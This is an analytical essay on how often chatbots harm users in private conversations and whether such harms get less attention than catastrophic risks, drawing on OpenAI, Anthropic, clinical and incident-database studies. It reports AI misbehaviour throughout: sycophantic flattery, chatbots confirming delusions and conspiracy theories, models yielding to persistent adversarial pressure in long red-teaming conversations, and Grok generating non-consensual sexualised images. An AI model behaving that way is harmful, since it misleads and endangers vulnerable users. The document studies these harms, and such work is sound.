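In this model, the only reason to delay adopting a new technology is that sectors might be unable to switch back. If they could always switch back, each should adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. The model does not separately account for whether victims recover. Deaths and bankruptcies both count as damage, and they affect when to adopt only through the size of that damage.

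The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative. The researchers chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include less extreme misuse. They warn that the conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most important is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do.

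Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption and gets a different answer. In his model, people can discover the harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 25% chance of also doing 60 of damage a year. Using it for one year has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. But if everyone uses it and any harm always comes to light in that year, society can stop if the technology is harmful and continue if it is safe. The second year is then worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, which brings the total to 2.5, so society should adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

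Gans compares the best speed of adoption in each case with the best speed if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who, without further evidence, expects the technology to do more good than harm.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, the same or faster for a pessimist |
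| In the laboratory | The same | Slower for an optimist, the same for a pessimist |

The two papers agree that an optimist should slow down when the harm can't be reversed. They disagree about where the evidence comes from, and the right answer probably differs between harms. Specialists can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and it would be reckless to find out by releasing the model. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over months of ordinary use, so a laboratory may never reproduce it. Gans similarly writes that laboratory learning is harder if AI interacts with human behaviour.

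Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that when a product's risk is uncertain enough, a regulator should limit it to a small group of users, study the results, and then allow a full release or order the company to withdraw it. In their model, this trial is useful only if the release is reversible. Otherwise, the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

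They also consider harms that users do to themselves through an AI product but overlook when choosing it. Normally a product that harms its users sells for less, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. If users ignore the harm, the price doesn't fall, and the gap between what the developer wants and what is good for society grows. A chatbot that makes a lonely person more isolated could easily be such a product.

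### How many AI actions are irreversible?

The same question arises on a much smaller scale each time an AI agent acts. An agent is an AI system that can use tools, such as those for running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how often such actions are irreversible. Researchers at the company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the traffic of customers who build products on its Claude models, then had Claude classify each call from its context.

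Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic checked and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

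Only eight in a thousand actions in the sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. That share is per action, and agents often take many actions to finish a task. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the real figure for most tasks should be lower. Anthropic could not check this because it could not link actions into whole tasks.

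The sample has other limits. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore earlier versions of their work, and long coding tasks contribute more calls than short ones. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests with no real consequences. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and the researchers expected agents to move into higher-stakes areas.

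An irreversible action need not be harmful. Emails to customers can't be unsent, but most do no damage. An agent that held each email for ten minutes before sending it would preserve an option in Sunstein's sense, since it would accept a short delay to keep the choice open. The measurement also covers only tool calls, so the 0.8% would not include a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, because the chatbot only writes a reply.

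### Deaths that repeat until somebody notices

The company behind the chatbot in case B can change the model overnight and prevent further deaths, so its decision to release the chatbot is reversible. That is a fair reason to be less cautious about releasing a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers than about publishing the same model's weights. But it doesn't make any of the 80 deaths a year less permanent, so it can't justify rating them as less severe.

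The ability to withdraw a product reduces harm only if somebody uses it. In the example at the start, a release that the company could withdraw was worth 18, on the assumption that it would always discover the harm in time. If it discovers the harm with probability *q*, the release is worth

$$18 - 0.2 \times 60 \times (1 - q) = 6 + 12q$$

Waiting was worth 8, so releasing is better only if *q* is more than one sixth. Below that, the company should treat the release almost as if it were irreversible. This assumes the company could learn the truth by waiting. If only real use can reveal the harm, as in Gans's model, waiting doesn't help, and the company has to improve its chances of noticing the harm. Gans assumes that full adoption always reveals a harm, but a harm can happen among 800 million users without anyone connecting the cases.

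A limited trial might not help much with case B. At one death a year for every 10 million users, a year-long trial with a million users would have about a 90% chance of no deaths. The company would need around 30 million users for a year to have a 95% chance of at least one death, and someone would then have to trace that death to a conversation. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for harms that take longer than a trial to appear, which would make such a trial even less informative.

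After a wide release, the death toll is roughly the yearly rate multiplied by the time the company takes to notice and fix the problem. In case B, there are one or two deaths if that takes a week, 80 if it takes a year, and 400 if it takes five years, though the product is equally "reversible" each time. Shortening the delay from a year to a week would save about 78 lives, which gives some idea of the value of looking for this kind of harm.

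Companies may also hesitate to act after they notice harm. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about building projects that go ahead without a proper environmental study. Breyer thought that officials become less willing to stop a project once it is under way. Companies could be similarly reluctant to withdraw a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom depend on it. Sunstein notes that people sometimes do better to give up flexibility and bind themselves in advance. A company could do this by announcing before release what evidence would make it withdraw a model.

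Whether the cause can be withdrawn affects how cases A and B compare, because it affects how long each risk lasts. Suppose the attackers in case A would rely on published weights, so nobody can remove the risk of 10 expected deaths a year. If the company in case B fixes its chatbot after one year, the chatbot will have contributed to 80 deaths, and the total expected deaths in case A will pass that number after eight years. Case A would then be the greater harm in the long run, even without any special weight for catastrophes. But if nobody notices the deaths in case B, they continue at 80 a year, and case A never catches up.

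## How common harmful private conversations are

Case B's death rate is invented, and nobody has a firm figure for a real chatbot. AI companies and researchers have instead measured how many users show signs of a crisis, how many conversations might mislead someone, and how often chatbots respond badly when a tester pushes them. These are easier to observe than the number of people hurt, but they don't measure that number.

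### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI defined worrying conversations in detail, had clinicians review the definitions, and estimated the share of ChatGPT's users whose conversations matched them in a given week. The third column of this table applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did for the first two rows. The last column applies them to the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reported in November 2026.

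| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The last column is a guess, because OpenAI has replaced its models since October 2025 and the shares may have changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new shares.

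Rare signs are hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose 0.06% of users are planning suicide in a given week, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.15% of all users, the same share as OpenAI's estimate, and about two thirds of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates. Its estimate could also be too low, since a detector would miss users who hide their plans.

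A weekly share doesn't convert directly into a yearly total. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for the year would be 1.2 million if they were the same people every week and about 62 million if they were different people each week.

These figures count users in distress, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. OpenAI published only part of what we would need to calculate prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which a given failure occurs. In its automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

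If the other 9% applied to all 1.2 million users, about 108,000 people a week would get a poor response. That is probably too high, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It estimated that the update cut poor responses about self-harm and suicide in ordinary use by 65%, but did not publish the rate before or after. Experts can also disagree about what counts as poor. Clinicians who rated the same responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

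### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that may undermine a user's judgement or control over their own life, a wider problem than mental health crises. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions, for example by sending a partner a break-up message written entirely by Claude.

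A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. For false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild and confirming a delusion was severe. These ratings measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what a user did next. They also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

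| Kind of risk | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | About 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements left to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | About 0.5% | None found |
| Personal decisions left to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | About 0.9% | 0.018% |

The middle column is approximate because it comes from the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer study (7,200, 7,883 and 13,172). Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

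Some conversations showed signs of serious real-world harm. In some, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users still believed the theories when the conversation ended. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice never go back and tell it.

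The classifier is less precise than these percentages suggest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's rating, but that is a loose test on a four-step scale. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one step of every human rating except severe. The study counts conversations, while OpenAI counts users. Someone who has ten conversations a week has ten chances of a bad one, so the share of users affected is probably higher than the share of conversations.

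The researchers also estimated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude, about 76,000 would have severe potential for false beliefs and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. By the same arithmetic, about 48,000 would show signs that a user had adopted a false belief. But other chatbots may have different users and behave differently.

To look for a trend, the researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise took months, and the people who leave feedback may have changed. Part of the rise came from more conversations about personal subjects, but the rates within those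 subjects also rose. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell by the end of the period.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief. A company that counted complaints would therefore tend to miss these cases.

### Tests with simulated patients

A company can't learn from complaints how its chatbot treats vulnerable people in general, but researchers can simulate those people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 30 users. Each user's profile combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as wanting praise for an extreme mental state or permission to do something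 risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Another AI model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest, meaning worst, for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and rose as conversations went on. They were much lower for simulated users with no mental health problem. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, which is almost the minimum, and GPT-5 was next at 3.02.

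Claude models also played the users and did the scoring. When the researchers repeated the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test with GPT-5 in both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That is still below 3.02, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude models had tested and scored all the other chatbots. The AI scores correlated only moderately with clinicians' ratings (0.49), although clinicians' ratings correlated even less with each other (0.41).

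The researchers also tested whether one reply can change the course of a conversation. They replaced the first clearly concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least five more turns. The average improvement was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

We can't estimate from these results how often such conversations happen. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, and each conversation ended when they succeeded or after ten turns. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the safeguards that companies build into their apps. The results show what may happen when a vulnerable person pushes a chatbot towards a bad answer.

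According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested several versions of ChatGPT with psychotic prompts in a March 2026 study. They concluded that every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses at a rate that would be unacceptable in a clinic.

### What happens in long conversations

Ten turns is short compared with the worst conversations in Anthropic's data, some of which ran to hundreds of exchanges. The clinical paper *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A test that stops early would miss this gradual decline.

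Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer tests on three models that anyone can download, in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. Each test began with a harmful request, either for specialist medical advice or for information about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pressing, and a separate safety model labelled every reply safe or unsafe. At first, 85% to 100% of replies were labelled safe. That fell to 38% to 61% by the 11th message after the request and 15% to 44% by the 101st.

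The history of the conversation seems to be part of the explanation. The simulated user's messages generally became safer over time, but the replies kept getting worse. Once a model has given way a little, its earlier replies stay in the text it is working from and may make it more likely to give way again.

Few real users press for weapon instructions for 50 turns, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. Two of the three models are quite small. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. The difference probably reflects different models and tests, and Salmani and Lewis did not test conversations about suicide.

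### Medical records

Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, they classified 28, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. For 64% of the 28, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones.

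According to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the team searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and had three people read the notes. That left 73 patients. Besides the 28, 17 had used AI in ways that seemed neutral, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. A cruder keyword count would have treated all 73 as cases.

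Of the 28 patients, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users, in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have come after that date. The excess is consistent with the model making things worse, but ChatGPT also gained many users in those years, and psychiatrists became more likely to ask about it.

A Danish team searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 (0.07%) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, called this the tip of the iceberg, since the team could find only cases that someone had written down. He also said that the study did not establish a causal link.

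Both studies leave out people who never sought treatment, and staff didn't ask every patient about chatbots in either one. The studies show that clinicians see such cases, but not how common the cases are among chatbot users.

### The deaths that would happen anyway

About 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization, or roughly nine in every 100,000 people. ChatGPT's 800 million users in October 2025 were about a tenth of the world's population. If ChatGPT had no effect on any of them and they died at the ordinary rate, the yearly number of suicides among them would be

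$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000$$

That is almost 1,400 deaths a week. Since these are weekly users, most would have used ChatGPT within a few days of their deaths, and some would have talked to it about suicide. Investigators could find many harrowing final conversations even if the chatbot had never contributed to a death.

The 72,000 figure is rough because suicide rates differ between countries and age groups, and OpenAI's users are not a random sample of the world's population. The world rate also includes small children, who almost never die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, so the rate among users could be higher.

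The same check applies to psychosis. About 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, which would be 2.4 million of the 800 million users, and other conditions can cause psychosis or mania too. OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users show possible signs in a week is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT causes psychosis, since it could reflect how many people are already ill.

The calculation also shows why counting deaths can't rule out harm. Chance alone would typically move a yearly total of 72,000 up or down by about 270, the square root of 72,000. Case B's 80 extra deaths would be too few to distinguish from that variation, even if someone knew the cause of every user's death.

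### What would show that a chatbot caused harm

A flagged conversation is several steps away from a harm caused by the chatbot. For a given week, the steps can be written as

$$\text{people hurt} = N \times s \times f \times d$$

Here *N* is the number of users, *s* is the share in a crisis, *f* is the share of those who get a harmful reply, and *d* is how much such a reply raises the chance of injury. OpenAI estimated *N* and *s*. The tests with simulated users give some idea of how large *f* can be under pressure. Almost no measurements so far give a value for *d*, and whether chatbots cause harm depends on it.

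People may turn to chatbots because they are already in trouble, which makes *d* hard to estimate. Age can also create a misleading link between chatbot use and psychosis. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice. Psychosis also most often begins at those ages, so many young people would be using a chatbot when they first became ill even if it played no part in their illness.

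The strongest evidence would come from an experiment. Researchers can't ethically give suicidal people a chatbot they expect to be harmful, but a company could switch on a new safeguard for a random half of its users a few months before the rest. If fewer people in that half attempted suicide or went to hospital, the safeguard would be the likely reason. Attempts and hospital admissions are much more common than deaths, so a difference in them would be easier to detect. The company would need its users' consent to see their medical records.

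Chat logs can also show the order of events. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a plan by researchers there and at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. If a delusion appeared in a patient's records before the first conversation about it, the chatbot didn't start it, though it could have made it worse.

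Harm often has no single cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one patient whose clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the patient's decline, but not the main one.

### Conversations that help

Some users say that a chatbot kept them from harming themselves. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Of these, 3%, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and students whom the app had harmed may have stopped using it. But a family's belief that a chatbot contributed to a death isn't proof of cause either, and it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony and dismiss the other.

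The Danish researchers found nearly as many patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively (32) as patients with possible harm (38). Constructive uses included understanding symptoms and feeling less lonely. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports preliminary evidence that chatbots built for mental health, such as Woebot and Wysa, may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. Benefits like these are even less visible than harms, because good conversations don't lead to lawsuits or hospital records.

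Suppose, for illustration, that the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in any week die by suicide at 50 times the ordinary rate. That would be about 5,400 deaths a year if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose also that 90% of these users get good replies that cut their risk by 5%, and 10% get bad replies that raise it by 30%. The good replies would prevent 243 deaths and the bad ones would cause 162, so the chatbot would save 81 lives a year on balance.

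A regulator deciding whether to ban the chatbot should look at the net 81 lives saved, but a company deciding what to fix should look at the 162 deaths, because it can improve the bad replies without giving up the good ones. A careless fix could make things worse. Making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all would prevent the 162 deaths but lose the 243 lives saved, for a net loss of 81 lives.

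### How much harm the evidence allows

The evidence on suicide is consistent with a very wide range of effects. At the low end, ChatGPT may prevent more deaths than it contributes to. At the high end, if the assumption of 5,400 deaths a year is about right and the chatbot contributed to 10% of them, that would be 540. Case B's 80 deaths would require a share of about 1.5%, which is plausible, though no study has established it. The assumption of 50 times the ordinary rate could also be far off. Users who died without showing explicit signs would add to the total.

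The count of false beliefs and regretted decisions depends on how much harm a case must involve to be included. If Claude's rates applied to 100 million conversations a day, tens of thousands would show signs that a user had been misled or had done something they regretted. Few would be as severe as a death, but some people lost relationships or money. Clinicians recorded far fewer psychoses, with 28 cases in more than three years at a large medical centre.

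Case B's 80 deaths seemed more certain than case A's 1% chance of an attack because they could be counted. For a real chatbot, though, a count would give only the total number of users who died. Someone would still have to judge how many of those deaths the chatbot contributed to, and that judgement might be no more reliable than the 1% estimate.

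## Whether private failures get less attention

Companies, regulators and researchers underweight a harm if they give it less attention than its expected harm warrants. A rough test compares two shares:

$$\text{weighting} = \frac{\text{share of attention}}{\text{share of expected harm}}$$

Suppose a company has $90 million to spend on case A, which is expected to cause 10 deaths a year, and case B, which is expected to cause 80. A proportional budget would give A $10 million and B $80 million. If the company instead gives each $45 million, B gets 50% of the money but accounts for 89% of the expected deaths. Its weighting is the ratio of those shares, about 0.56, and anything below 1 suggests underweighting. The test is rough because a company that could fix B for $5 million would have no reason to spend another $75 million on it.

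Nobody can calculate this fraction for real chatbots because the harm they do is so uncertain. Researchers have measured attention instead. This helps most where attention is close to zero, since even a moderate harm would then be underweighted. Attention is closest to zero in safety testing, while expert opinion and company filings don't show the same neglect.

### What experts worry about

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. One of the risks, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust an AI system too much or come to depend on it emotionally. It ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most.

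Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, so only the 111 who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while all 272 could choose it as a top concern. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more striking, or that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

There is good reason to suspect the scale. It has columns for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none for psychological harm, although the researchers wanted to cover it. An expert who expected chatbots to make ten million people lonelier would have had no obvious place to record that. The scale's steps are also wide. One death and 99 deaths are both "substantial", and "severe" runs up to a million deaths.

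Taken at face value, the study is evidence against the idea that private failures get too little attention. If the severity ratings capture how much harm the experts expect, and their top concerns show where their attention goes, overreliance gets more attention than it warrants. If the severity scale misses much of the harm, eighth place could be about right or even too low. Concern is also different from funding or staffing, and only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company.

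The category is also a poor match for private failures. One expert based a severity rating partly on lawyers who filed court papers citing invented cases. Another cited suicides linked to emotional dependence, but under a different risk, loss of human agency. The experts were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and the researchers warn that such people often overestimate extreme outcomes. The experts gave all 24 risks, including overreliance, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with sensible precautions.

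### What researchers study and test

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI published by five large AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six concerned behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

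Behavioural papers made up roughly 0.4% of the total for both the universities (16 of about 3,600) and the companies (six of about 1,500). Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the neglect they found, but those can't be the whole explanation if universities neglected the topic just as much.

The finding of zero papers on relationships may be an undercount. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", and a paper on loneliness might use none of them. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study of ChatGPT and emotional well-being, including a four-week experiment with almost 1,000 people. Even if the search found only one in five behavioural papers, their true share would still be about 2%.

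Tests of new models show a similar gap. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models, based on how fully each report described tests for seven social impacts. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence. One interviewee said companies focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputations. Another said companies often run evaluations only if these help sales or regulators require them.

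Reuel and colleagues did not include users' well-being among their seven impacts. They chose impacts that a developer can assess without knowing how people will use the model, and left effects on people for later study. Their scores therefore don't measure how often developers test for emotional harm.

*Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites a review of 144 open datasets for safety testing, most of which covered dangerous, toxic, biased or private content, with little on emotional harm. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) concluded that current evaluations concentrate on what models can do and offer no systematic way to assess how models affect users. This is the best evidence that private failures are underweighted, because the harm would have to be tiny to justify so little attention. However, it concerns only published tests, and companies also run tests that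 they don't publish.

By one count, public tests neglect catastrophes even more. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted nearly 195,000 test questions by the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice. About 88% related to harmful manipulation and only 0.4%, or 844 questions, to loss of control. But almost 105,000 of the manipulation questions tested whether a model makes things up, which reveals little about how it treats a lonely user. Counting questions is also a crude measure of effort, since one realistic test of whether an AI agent can escape control might take weeks to build.

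Newer tests such as *CAREBench* (2026), which examines how models handle risks to children, cover emotional harm directly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 almost never failed in several categories involving malicious people, but it failed 26% of the tests in which a chatbot takes the place of a therapist and 17% of those on emotional dependence. This pattern could mean that Anthropic worked harder on malicious users than on dependent ones, or that refusing a criminal is easier than responding well to an unhappy child. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had high failure rates in categories such as grooming and scams, so not every model shows this pattern.

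### What incident databases record

Anyone who ranks AI harms by past events will probably use a public incident database, and the main ones depend on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

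Small differences at each filter compound. If half of all cases passed each one, one case in 64 would reach the database. If only 30% passed each one, about one in 1,400 would. Mengesha and colleagues think the database is likely to include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and unlikely to include a slow or subtle harm.

Researchers tried to count the conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. After they removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's AI incident monitor, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

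The monitor mostly records deaths and injuries, while the estimate includes any reply that failed to discourage a user. The estimate is probably also too high, because it relies on failure rates from OpenAI's difficult test conversations. But even if it were 100 times too high, there would have been 40,000 of these conversations in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that for harms this private, researchers need surveys and data from the companies.

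The databases' definitions also exclude some harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. A pupil who gradually stops thinking for herself would therefore be unlikely to appear in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, also says dependency is probably under-counted. Every account in its collection came from an adult third party, such as a journalist or a regulator.

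The habits of a few volunteers also affect how many reports an incident gets. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, and that one prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One contributor described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out.

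This shows that the databases under-record private failures. People underweight those failures only if they treat the databases as a measure of harm. Someone who did so would also overlook case A.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that could matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared those disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

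Companies missed 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78% of those that harmed society, so by this measure harm to individuals gets more attention. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that injured people can complain or sue, which makes their injury a cost for the company. When the harm is a decline in the quality of news, no particular person can sue.

That explanation suggests a problem for private failures, because users who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them won't sue either. The researchers found that Tesla discloses the risk of drivers relying too much on its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap leave the risks from their chatbots largely undisclosed. However, the gap has narrowed for a group of risks that includes overreliance, with the share of incidents missed falling from 76% before 2024 to 30% since then.

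Filings are a limited guide to priorities because they are meant to protect investors. The study also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private. Developers' own descriptions of their models provide another check. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks listed in 64,116 of these descriptions with recorded incidents. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, it found that both developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation, which often affect one victim at a time.

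### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) what had happened. Before the release, it ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked for dangerous answers and asked expert testers to try the model. It also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests looked good and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

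None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which had weakened an older signal that limited flattery. Asking users whether they liked the replies was a poor way to catch the problem, because people often enjoy flattery. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not treated sycophancy as a safety concern that could block a launch. It has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block launches.

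The update is good evidence that OpenAI underweighted a private failure before release. OpenAI recognised afterwards that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that the flattery raised concerns about mental health. But it was able to act within days of the release because the change affected many conversations at once and the examples were easy to recognise and share. A flaw that appeared in one conversation in a million would be much harder to notice.

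### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok published the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

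X limited public image-making with Grok before there were effective limits on private use. On 9 January 2026, X began letting only paying subscribers make images in public replies, while people could still make them for free in the separate Grok app. A few days later, X announced that it had stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in revealing clothing, whoever asked. When Reuters reporters tested the chatbot privately later that month, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said the person had not consented.

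X's decision to deal with public images first was reasonable. A public image humiliates its subject in front of strangers and can spread further without Grok's help, so it probably does more harm than a private one. The continuing failure to block private images is harder to defend, because the user can later post the image or send it to the victim's school. But pressure from regulators and the press may explain X's choices better than any judgement about harm, and one company's conduct doesn't establish a general pattern. The EU's later ban applies to the systems that make such images, whether or not anyone posts them.

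### Judging influence operations by their audience

OpenAI's threat reports describe misuse of its models, including for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The company rates these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 before joining OpenAI as an investigator. In category 1, a campaign stays within one community on one platform. It moves up as it reaches other communities and platforms, then the news media, then celebrities who repeat it. Category 6 is for campaigns that prompt a policy response or another concrete action, or that call for violence. OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, covered five campaigns and rated none above category 2.

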